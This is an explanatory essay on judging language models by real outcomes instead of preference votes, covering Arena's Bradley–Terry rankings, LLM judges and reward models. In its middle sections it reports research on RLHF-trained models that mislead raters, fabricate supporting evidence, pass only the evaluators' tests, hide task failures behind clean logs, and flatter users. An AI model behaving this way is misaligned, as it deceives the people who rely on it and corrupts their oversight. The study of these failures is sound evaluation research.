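# Evaluating language models by outcomes instead of human preference votes

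## How pairwise preference evaluation works and what it is meant to measure

One common way to tell which of two language models is better is to ask people. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A statistical procedure turns many such choices into a preference score for each model, and the scores into a ranking. The best-known ranking of this kind belongs to Arena, a public voting platform called Chatbot Arena, and then LMArena, until January 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, every major AI laboratory uses it, and its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

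A preference vote records which of two answers looked better to one person at one moment. Whether the answer then helped that person is a separate question, and a growing body of research tries to measure this directly by checking whether people made the right decision, finished a job, or retained a skill.

### From one vote to a published score

A visitor to Arena types a question of their own. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The visitor votes for one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting first if the choice is hard. The names appear only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because so many different people would struggle to share one scoring scheme. They also filter out conversations that mention a model's name or its maker.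 By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most voters judged a single reply from each model. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models.

A plain win rate would be a poor summary of all this, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. On the scale that leaderboards borrow from chess, the formula is

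P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. With equal scores the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or about 64% of votes. A lead of 18 points gives about 53%. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with e in place of 10 and no 400, which only changes the units. And since only differences enter the formula, a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself: add 50 points to every model and every prediction stays the same.

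A computer finds the scores by starting with provisional ones and adjusting them to make the total penalty across all votes as small as possible. The penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability, calculated from the current scores, of the voter's actual choice. It is about 0.1 for a choice with a 90% probability and about 2.3 for one with a 10% probability. Two models that were never compared directly still get comparable scores through the opponents they share.

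Arena draws some pairs of models more often than others. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allow extra draws for new and leading models, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for this when it fits the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the list. The rules also let developers test unreleased variants privately, which affects the ranking too. The platform used to publish Elo scores, a chess rating that updates after each game. It switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The company has released its code and some of its data as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can now rerun the calculation.

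On the November leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. By the formula, a seven-point lead means Carbon should win about 51% of votes between the two. A week later, with the scores unchanged, the margins of error were ±10 for Carbon, on 4,255 votes, and ±5 for Argon, on 28,856, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The two ranges overlap, so it is unclear from the votes which model is ahead. For such cases, Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places the margins allow.

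The formula predicts that the leader would beat the fifteenth entry, a version of Meta's Muse Spark with 1,493 points, in only 55% of votes. A difference of fourteen places can therefore be hard for a single user to notice. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model with 1,305 points, should still win more than one in five votes against the leader.

A score also averages over whatever people happened to ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. The formula would convert the first result to a lead of almost 600 points and the second to a lead of about 23. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance, and the combined score tells someone who wants help choosing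 a film very little.

### Why voting spread

The older way to compare models is a fixed test with an answer key, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects. Fixed tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but Chiang and colleagues list several problems with them. Their questions are closed-ended, while people mostly ask open-ended ones. Nobody can write a definitive answer key for many hard tasks, such as writing a wedding speech. Test questions also end up in training data, after which a high score may reflect memorization more than skill. A site where visitors bring new questions every day avoids most of these problems.

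Another, more immediate reason for measuring preference was that standard tests could hardly distinguish raw language models from the chat assistants that developers had begun to train from them in 2023, even though users plainly liked the assistants better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a raw model, and Vicuna-13B, a chat assistant built from it, both answered correctly. When asked how this affects the user's daily life, LLaMA repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote three neat paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, acting as judge, found Vicuna's answer relevant and accurate, and almost any reader would have chosen it.

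However, Vicuna wrongly wrote that the Fed's purchases may push up mortgage and car loan rates. Buying bonds raises their price and normally pushes interest rates down. Vicuna's answer was still the better of the two, but it could have misled someone deciding whether to fix their mortgage rate.

Zheng and colleagues called human preference "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation. Much of the later argument about leaderboards depends on whether this strong claim is true. The best early evidence for it is a check that Chiang and colleagues ran on their own voters. They asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models without knowing which model was which, and to look up the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79%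 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo won 87% to 89% of its battles with Llama-2-13B when the students judged them, compared with 81% in the original votes.

The votes therefore agree fairly well with careful reading, at least where one model is clearly stronger. But the students also judged the responses by reading them, so they could check whether a claim was true but had no way to find out what happened to the person who had asked. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and this group's questions may not resemble those that people ask at work.

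### Stand-ins for the voter

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often automate the judging. One option is an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that compares or grades other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues describe three formats, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution provided. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

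"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also found faults in GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when two very similar answers swapped order. The paper's remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts matched. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. Giving it a reference solution reduced that to 3. Current models are much better at mathematics than that 2023 model, but bias has persisted. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

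The usual test of an LLM judge is how often it agrees with people's choices. By that test, a judge with none of these faults would predict votes perfectly, including votes for a confident paragraph that has the interest rates the wrong way round. LLM judges make preference cheaper to measure, but they bring the measurement closer to outcomes only when they are given information that the voters lacked, such as the reference solutions.

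The other stand-in is the reward model, which learns from a large set of human choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Unlike a pairwise judge, a reward model scores each answer separately. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for automated judges, counts the answer with the higher score as the preferred one. Developers usually train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with scores for single answers. Training adjusts the model until the answers people chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected.

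Developers use reward models to train language models as well as to rank them. The model in training writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *FairJudge* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that LLM judges now score answers for training too. Arena's votes have also become training material. In October 2026, Arena described a method that combined 5 million of its votes with written criteria and lifted an image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard. If votes and results differ, the difference can therefore affect how models behave as well as how they rank.

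### Four links from answer to result

Suppose a woman notices, two days after a long flight, that one calf is swollen and sore, and she asks a chatbot whether she needs a doctor. One model writes a warm, well-organised page on muscle strain, with stretches, and suggests waiting a week. Another says in two sentences that swelling in one leg after a flight can mean a blood clot and that she should have it looked at today.

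Suppose a user asks a model about a symptom that could be a blood clot. She reads the answer, forms a first impression of it, and then either calls her doctor or lies down with an ice pack. The result may be that a doctor finds a clot in time, that nobody finds it, or that there was no clot and she lost an afternoon. On Arena, she would vote after the first impression, but she wants a good result. That result is the objective, and anything evaluators measure in its place because it is quicker or cheaper to observe, including a vote, is a proxy for it. An outcome measure records either the result itself or a step closer to it than the first impression, so a count of how many such users booked an appointment would qualify.

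Any of the links between the quality of an answer, her vote, her actions and her health can fail. She may prefer the long answer because it is kind and thorough. She may vote for the blunt one, mean to go, and not go. Or she may follow the bad advice and be well in a week because it was only a strain. Since a good result can follow a bad answer, a single outcome is weak evidence about the model. An evaluator who measures outcomes needs many cases and a way to separate the model's contribution from luck, the surgery's opening hours and the doctor's skill. Each step beyond the vote takes more time and money and adds causes unrelated to the model, which is partly why votes are popular.

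On a public voting site, a vote may also have no real-world outcome to measure. For example, a hobbyist might invent a sore calf to see how two models respond. The vote may be sincere, but the hobbyist has no medical problem that either answer could affect.

### Earlier attempts to measure by results

In a mid-1990s book on evaluating language-processing systems, Karen Spärck Jones and Julia Galliers described this distinction as one between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. An intrinsic evaluation judges a system's output against what the system should produce, while an extrinsic one measures what the system contributes to the activity it serves. For a translated repair manual, an intrinsic evaluation would check whether the translation is accurate and fluent, and an extrinsic one would check whether a mechanic using it fixes the pump. A preference vote falls somewhere between the two.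 It seems extrinsic because it comes from a user, but the user is judging the text.

Marilyn Walker and colleagues tried to connect the two sides in 1997, for telephone systems that gave out information such as train times. Their framework, *PARADISE*, treats user satisfaction as the thing to explain, and explains it by task success and by the costs of the dialogue, for example its length or how often the caller had to repeat something. In outline:

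Performance = α·N(κ) − (w_1·N(c_1) + w_2·N(c_2) + …)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, each c is a cost, and N puts all the measures on a common scale. Kappa compares the details the system recorded, such as the departure city, with those the task called for, and corrects for the agreement expected from guessing. If 90% of details match and guessing would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A linear regression on users' questionnaire answers sets the weights α and w, which show how much each factor matters to satisfaction.

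The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes one application in which only task success and the number of repetitions were significant predictors of user satisfaction. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on satisfaction ratings, since callers were happier when the system completed their task. But callers gave their ratings after the whole dialogue, when they could often tell whether they had what they came for, whereas Arena voters seldom can tell. The fitted formula also did not transfer reliably, predicting satisfaction much better on some other systems than on others, and the framework could not distinguish between groups of users. Task success was weighted only by how well it predicted satisfaction, so if callers had loved a system that sent them to the wrong platform, the regression would have given success a low weight.

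In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued that because machines have no needs of their own, they should be evaluated by how well they serve a person who has an interest in the outcome. If a machine orders my dinner, they suggested, I can judge it by whether I enjoy the dish. They applied this idea to advice. A model reads a real problem posted on Reddit, such as one from a student who panics at dead animals and whose teacher insists on a dissection, and writes a reply. It passes if its advice is at least as helpful to the advice-seeker as what people write.

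The researchers measured something narrower, which was how often people found a model's advice more helpful than the top-rated human reply. They collected 200 situations from late October and early November 2020 and paired each model's advice with that reply. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair without knowing which reply was which, and the majority decided. The best model, a version of Google's T5 trained on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice, won 14.5% of the time. GPT-3, which had no such training, won 4%, no more than a program that looked up the most similar old question and copied its top reply. The bar was high, since even the second-best human reply won only 41%. These results are old, and today's models write far better advice.

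The design is a pairwise comparison with strangers as raters. Workers could mark the losing advice as "dangerous", as they did with 10% of GPT-3's, but they were only predicting harm. Zellers and colleagues considered a test closer to their principle. They wrote that the ideal might be to post the machine's advice on Reddit and see how the community scored it. They decided against it because a person in real trouble might act on machine-written advice, believing that people had endorsed it, and come to harm. Even that test would have counted upvotes, and nobody in the study asked the original posters what they did or how it turned out.

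## What a rater's vote misses

Raters can vote honestly and still choose the wrong answer. Arena voters usually gain nothing by voting dishonestly, and neither did the workers who judged the Reddit advice for Zellers and colleagues. But a rater may be unable to check whether an answer is right, may reward a feature that doesn't help her, or may like an answer that harms her later. Asking voters to be more careful might catch some false claims, but it would do little about appealing advice that turns out badly.

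### Answers the rater cannot check

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a clumsy sentence, so quick ratings may reflect accuracy only weakly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers estimated that refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and mistakes in repeating information from the prompt lowered it much less.

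The workers also had trouble recognising factual errors. They agreed closely on which texts were refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on which ones contained false claims (0.64). As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers marked these off-topic answers as false more often than the rest, though there was no reason for them to be less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick opinion of a text, which then affects how they judge everything else about it.

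In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers with a hidden instruction that told the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rate. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but by the researchers' count they contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

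Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. That figure is harder to interpret, because good answers may sound more assertive. The researchers had a hypothesis to test and supplied the "true" error rates themselves, and they admit these rates are not strictly unbiased.

Developers can make a model more convincing without intending to. If raters are fooled by a certain kind of wrong answer, a reward model trained on their votes will tend to score it highly too. Training the language model on those scores, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), will then make such answers more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects accuracy and people's ability to judge it.

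The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python code to solve a problem. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model for the reading task, once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for code. They had noticed that people checking a program typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a small coding model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

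Then 35 experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students judged the models' answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved | Share of wrong judgements, before → after | Share of wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
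|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The readers in the second row were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained reading models picked out or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. The coding model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others, and its code became harder to read.

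The time limits explain part of this. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so nobody could read it all in three minutes. The wrong option was also the one that had tempted most people in the original dataset. With easier questions or more time, the readers would surely have made fewer mistakes. But Arena voters don't have to spend even three minutes on a vote, and the Arena reward model shows that ordinary votes have enough of this weakness for training to exploit. The two models in the study had about 7 billion parameters each and are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, but it might also write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers.

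### When hiding a failure wins the vote

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a mathematical account of the problem. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that a rater sees everything the model did. She may choose inconsistently, but the chance that she picks A over B depends on how good A and B really are. Lang and colleagues assumed instead that she sees only part of what happened and guesses the rest. In outline, her choices then follow this formula:

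P(she picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(V(o_B) − V(o_A)))

Here o_A is what the rater can observe of A. V(o_A) is the average value of everything that might have produced that observation, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. This is the Bradley–Terry curve with the rater's estimates in place of true values. Given enough votes, training will find the model with the highest average estimate, which may not be the best model for the user.

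Suppose a user asks an assistant to set up a nightly backup of her files, and the setup works 60% of the time. A working backup is worth 10 to her. A failure that she knows about is worth 0, because she can try something else. A failure that she does not know about is worth −10, because one day she will lose her files. Three assistants succeed equally often but report differently:

- The frank assistant prints any error messages.
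- The concealing assistant suppresses them, so its log always looks clean.
- The elaborate assistant reports failures, and after each success it also makes the user sit through a long demonstration that the backup works. This costs her time and reduces the value of a success from 10 to 7.

Suppose a working backup is worth 10 and a failed one −10. A trusting rater, who believes that 90% of clean logs come from working backups, values a clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. A suspicious rater, who puts the share at 70%, values it at 4.

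| Assistant | True average value | Trusting rater's average estimate | Suspicious rater's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Concealing | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Elaborate | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The frank assistant serves the user best, but neither rater puts it first. The trusting rater favours the assistant that hides its failures, and the suspicious rater favours the one that wastes her time. Suppose the frank and concealing assistants compete on a leaderboard and succeed and fail on the same tasks. In 60% of comparisons, their logs look identical and the votes split evenly. In the other 40%, the frank assistant's log shows an error message and the concealing assistant's log looks clean, so the rater almost always picks the clean one. The concealing assistant wins about 70% of the votes, which would give it a lead of almost 150 points under Arena's formula.

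Telling raters how often clean logs hide failures would not fix this. A rater who knew that 40% of the concealing assistant's clean logs hide a failure would value a clean log at 2 and still prefer it to an admitted failure at 0. She would need to see whether the backup works.

Lang and colleagues call the concealing assistant's fault deceptive inflation and the elaborate assistant's fault overjustification. They proved that, under their assumptions, if training on such ratings favours a model that is not truly the best, that model must have at least one of these faults compared with the best one. They also examined whether developers could correct for this by working out what raters had been able to see. Sometimes this recovers the true values, but in other cases two different sets of values would produce exactly the same votes, so collecting more votes cannot show which set is right.

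A theorem about the end point of training doesn't establish how often real models reach it. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study are a fairly close match to the theorem, though, since the evaluators saw only the results of the tests they ran and had to guess about the rest. The problem should also grow as models take on longer tasks, because a rater can read all of a short answer but will probably read only the summary when a model has edited forty files.

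### Features that win votes without necessarily helping

Raters can also give too much credit to a quality they can easily see, and length is the obvious candidate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines length by comparing what people say they want from a chatbot with what they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries rated how important various qualities were to them and then held several conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100.

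On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and of factual, informative answers at 89. The survey had no question about length or formatting. Yet among replies to the same message, after adjusting for which model wrote each one, length had the strongest link with the score. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. The same increase in relevance to the message, which software measured by comparing the two texts, was associated with 3.7 more points. Lists and headings were associated with another 1.9 points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. In later turns, participants compared two replies from the same model, and the longer reply still tended to score higher, although the effect fell to 1.8 points.

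Participants also thought longer replies were more factual and informative. This suggests that length can influence raters in the same way as the assertive tone that Hosking and colleagues studied. The density of numbers and names in a reply had almost no relation to how factual participants thought it was.

The study cannot show that padding wins votes, because its scores do not separate padding from useful extra words, and the replies probably contained both. Nobody checked the replies for accuracy either. Half of them had 57 words or fewer, and an answer that short may leave out something the user needs. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, compared with 7% who asked for shorter ones. Both figures come from an automatic search that missed most indirect requests.

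The participants had some insight into their own tastes. People who cared more about a particular quality gave higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong in that quality. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities from the text itself, using simple counts and comparisons, people's stated priorities had no clear relation to what they rewarded. The crudeness of these measures may fully explain this result. Alternatively, people may share an impression of which models seem factual that depends partly on things like length.

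A developer can use these results without knowing which explanation is right. If longer replies score higher, a model that writes longer replies will climb the ranking, whether or not anyone learns more from them. To find out whether the extra length helps, someone would have to randomly give people either long or short replies and compare how well they do the task.

### Answers that please now and cost later

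Sometimes a rater is able to judge an answer and likes it, but it is still bad for her. This can happen with advice about personal conflicts, because people enjoy hearing that they are in the right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

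Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of this sycophancy. In two of them, each participant imagined being in one of four quarrels from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or told them, as the forum had, that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, the researchers created two versions of this chatbot by instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

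Participants preferred the sycophantic version, rating its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. The increase was about 9% in the live chats and in the first of the imagined quarrels. Participants also trusted it more, and in the live chats they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

Participants who read sycophantic replies were also less willing to make peace. The researchers asked whether participants felt they should apologise, do something to improve the situation, or change their own behaviour. Those who read sycophantic replies were 28% and 21% less willing to do so in the imagined quarrels, and 10% less willing in the live chats. Their belief that they had been in the right was 62% and 43% higher in the imagined quarrels, and 25% higher in the live chats. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of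 those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

A warmer or cooler writing style made no significant difference to these effects on judgement. Participants rated a reply lower and trusted it less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the reply changed their minds just as much. Many people also described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so a warning label would probably not help much, and neither would asking voters to reward objectivity.

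The experiments have important weaknesses. They compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved, but included no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people resenting criticism or giving in to it. It is also not always clear that being less willing to apologise is a bad result. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had already found the writer at fault, but the quarrel was not the participant's own. In the live chats, the quarrels were real, but nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In both cases, the researchers recorded people's intentions shortly after the conversation but did not find out whether anyone made up with a friend.

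*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled some of these gaps by adding a neutral chatbot, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and by letting people choose between systems. In one experiment, 500 participants had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled systems: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic system, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

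This comes closer to an Arena vote than the ratings in the earlier experiments. People who chose the sycophantic system were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often praised its objectivity. A single vote would not show which of these reasons was behind it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot in 12 sessions, and a fourth group used no chatbot. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot came to see it as closer to friends and family as a source of advice. They were also less satisfied with their contact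 with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

That difference is small, and the groups did not differ on several other measures. The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group and felt just as well understood by them. Intellectual humility was also the same in both groups, although the researchers had expected sycophancy to affect it. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than a conversation with a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so these findings do not contradict theirs, but they suggest that the disapproving chatbot may account for part of the earlier result.

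The two papers provide strong evidence that people tend to prefer a sycophantic chatbot, and weaker evidence that it harms them. The preference appeared in ratings, intentions to return and a direct choice. The evidence of harm consists of intentions and a slight drop in reported satisfaction, with no sign so far that people withdraw from others. Even the weaker evidence matters to an evaluator, because votes would favour the sycophantic system regardless of how much harm it did, if any. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

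### When correct answers also look better

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons can still be closely related to accuracy when questions have known answers. They took five established tests of school mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and reasoning, and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write their own answers. They then ranked between 10 and 27 models on each test in two ways, by the share of correct answers and by a Bradley–Terry score from pairwise comparisons.

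The two rankings were very similar on four of the five tests. On the graduate-level science test, for example, they differed on the order of only four of the 45 pairs among the ten models. The exception was SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where they differed on 11 of 55 pairs. The paper's abstract gives a Spearman correlation above 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but the detailed results support that figure only for the other four tests.

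The judges in this study were language models, not people, and the main one was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The instructions, unlike Arena's, told the judge that the answers might be wrong and asked only which one it was more confident was correct, whereas an Arena voter can also reward charm, speed or a pleasant layout. Every question in the tests had a correct answer.

Even so, the result is impressive, because the judge often had little basis for choosing between answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions correctly itself. When it marked single answers as right or wrong, the resulting ranking had 38% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 20% for the pairwise method. In almost 58% of all comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness.

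In many of those cases, the judge seems to have voted against answers that repeated themselves after reaching a conclusion. Models that did this also tended to be less accurate. To test whether the repetition itself mattered, Remeli and Hardt added it to one of two answers that were both correct or both incorrect. The judge's chance of picking that answer fell from 65% to 29%. When only one of the two answers was correct, the added repetition made no clear difference. Appearance therefore influenced the votes, but here it mostly led the judge to favor the more accurate model. Correcting the scores for length, formatting and the judge's preference for related models changed the rankings very little.

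A ranking can survive many poor judgements if the judge's arbitrary choices favour neither model. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 28% of questions, only B is right on 18%, and both are right or both are wrong on the remaining 54%. If the judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time when there is only one, and tosses a coin when both are right or both are wrong, A wins 53% of the comparisons. The coin tosses cancel out on average, so with enough comparisons A will rank first.

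Now suppose B's developer gives it a more appealing style, so that it wins 60% of the evenly matched comparisons. A's share falls to just under 48%. B now ranks first, even though its accuracy has not changed and the judge is still as good at spotting the one correct answer. Remeli and Hardt did not test what happens when developers train a model to win comparisons, and list this as an open question. Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward built from Arena votes. People then approved of its answers more often, but its accuracy hardly changed.

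*Correct Looks Better*, a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML, presents side-by-side comparisons as "more reliable than recent debates have suggested" in a lay summary on the conference's website. That seems right for factual and mathematical questions, as long as nobody has tuned the models to impress the judge. Even with a mediocre judge and no answer key, an evaluator can probably rank models by accuracy. The method gives only their order, so one model will come first even if they all do badly. It also doesn't apply to the advice that Cheng and colleagues studied, for which no answer key exists and any harm comes after the vote.

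## How vote aggregation and developer competition distort rankings

A ranking could mislead even if every voter chose the answer that would help her more, because Arena combines votes from people who want different things, and developers decide which versions of their models compete.

### One score for everyone

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single strength, the same for every voter and every prompt, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C even more often than it beats B. The calculation also requires a fair sample of comparisons, not one selected to flatter particular models, and every model must be linked to the others through shared opponents.

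Imagine three equally large groups of voters who compare three models:

- Programmers rank the models A, B, C, from best to worst.
- Students rank them B, C, A.
- Novelists rank them C, A, B.

Suppose a leaderboard's voters are split equally among programmers, novelists and a third group. Programmers and novelists prefer model A to model B, so A wins two-thirds of its votes against B. B likewise wins two-thirds against C, and C wins two-thirds against A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing. Anyone reading the leaderboard would think the models were interchangeable, although every voter has a clear favourite. Collecting more votes from the same mix of voters would only make the tie look more certain. If twice as many programmers voted, the ranking would become A, B, C, which is the programmers' own order, even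 though the models hadn't changed.

Real groups also differ, though they overlap far more than these. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for the HUMAINE project. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. The study covered 28 models and 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

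The researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for disagreement between groups of voters. Each language model has a general strength, plus adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. Census figures determine how much each group counts in the overall ranking.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best by this measure. Below it, the order depended a good deal on age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

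Some of this movement is noise. Each group made roughly 1,850 to 2,640 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should affect age, political and ethnic groups about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why age mattered nearly twice as much as politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues work at Prolific, which recruited the participants through its platform and has a commercial interest in showing that carefully chosen samples matter.

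The study also found that people often chose an overall winner without being able to tell the models apart on trust, ethics and safety. They declared a tie on that quality in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. An ordinary chat may seldom give them a reason to trust one model more than the other. If so, an overall vote is weak evidence of which model is more trustworthy, even when the voter cares about trust.

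### Picking the best of many variants

Developers often have several candidate versions of a model shortly before release. Suppose ten of them are equally good and each is scored on its own sample of votes. Chance will make some scores too high and others too low. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true score, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score. With 1,000 votes each against similar opponents, the standard error is about 11 points on Arena's scale, so picking the best of ten adds about 17 points. With 10,000 votes each, the gain is about 5 points. Scoring the chosen version on new votes would remove this gain, because it comes from chance.

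Real candidates also differ from one another. If voters prefer one version's tone or layout, testing will identify that version, and its advantage will remain however many new votes are collected.

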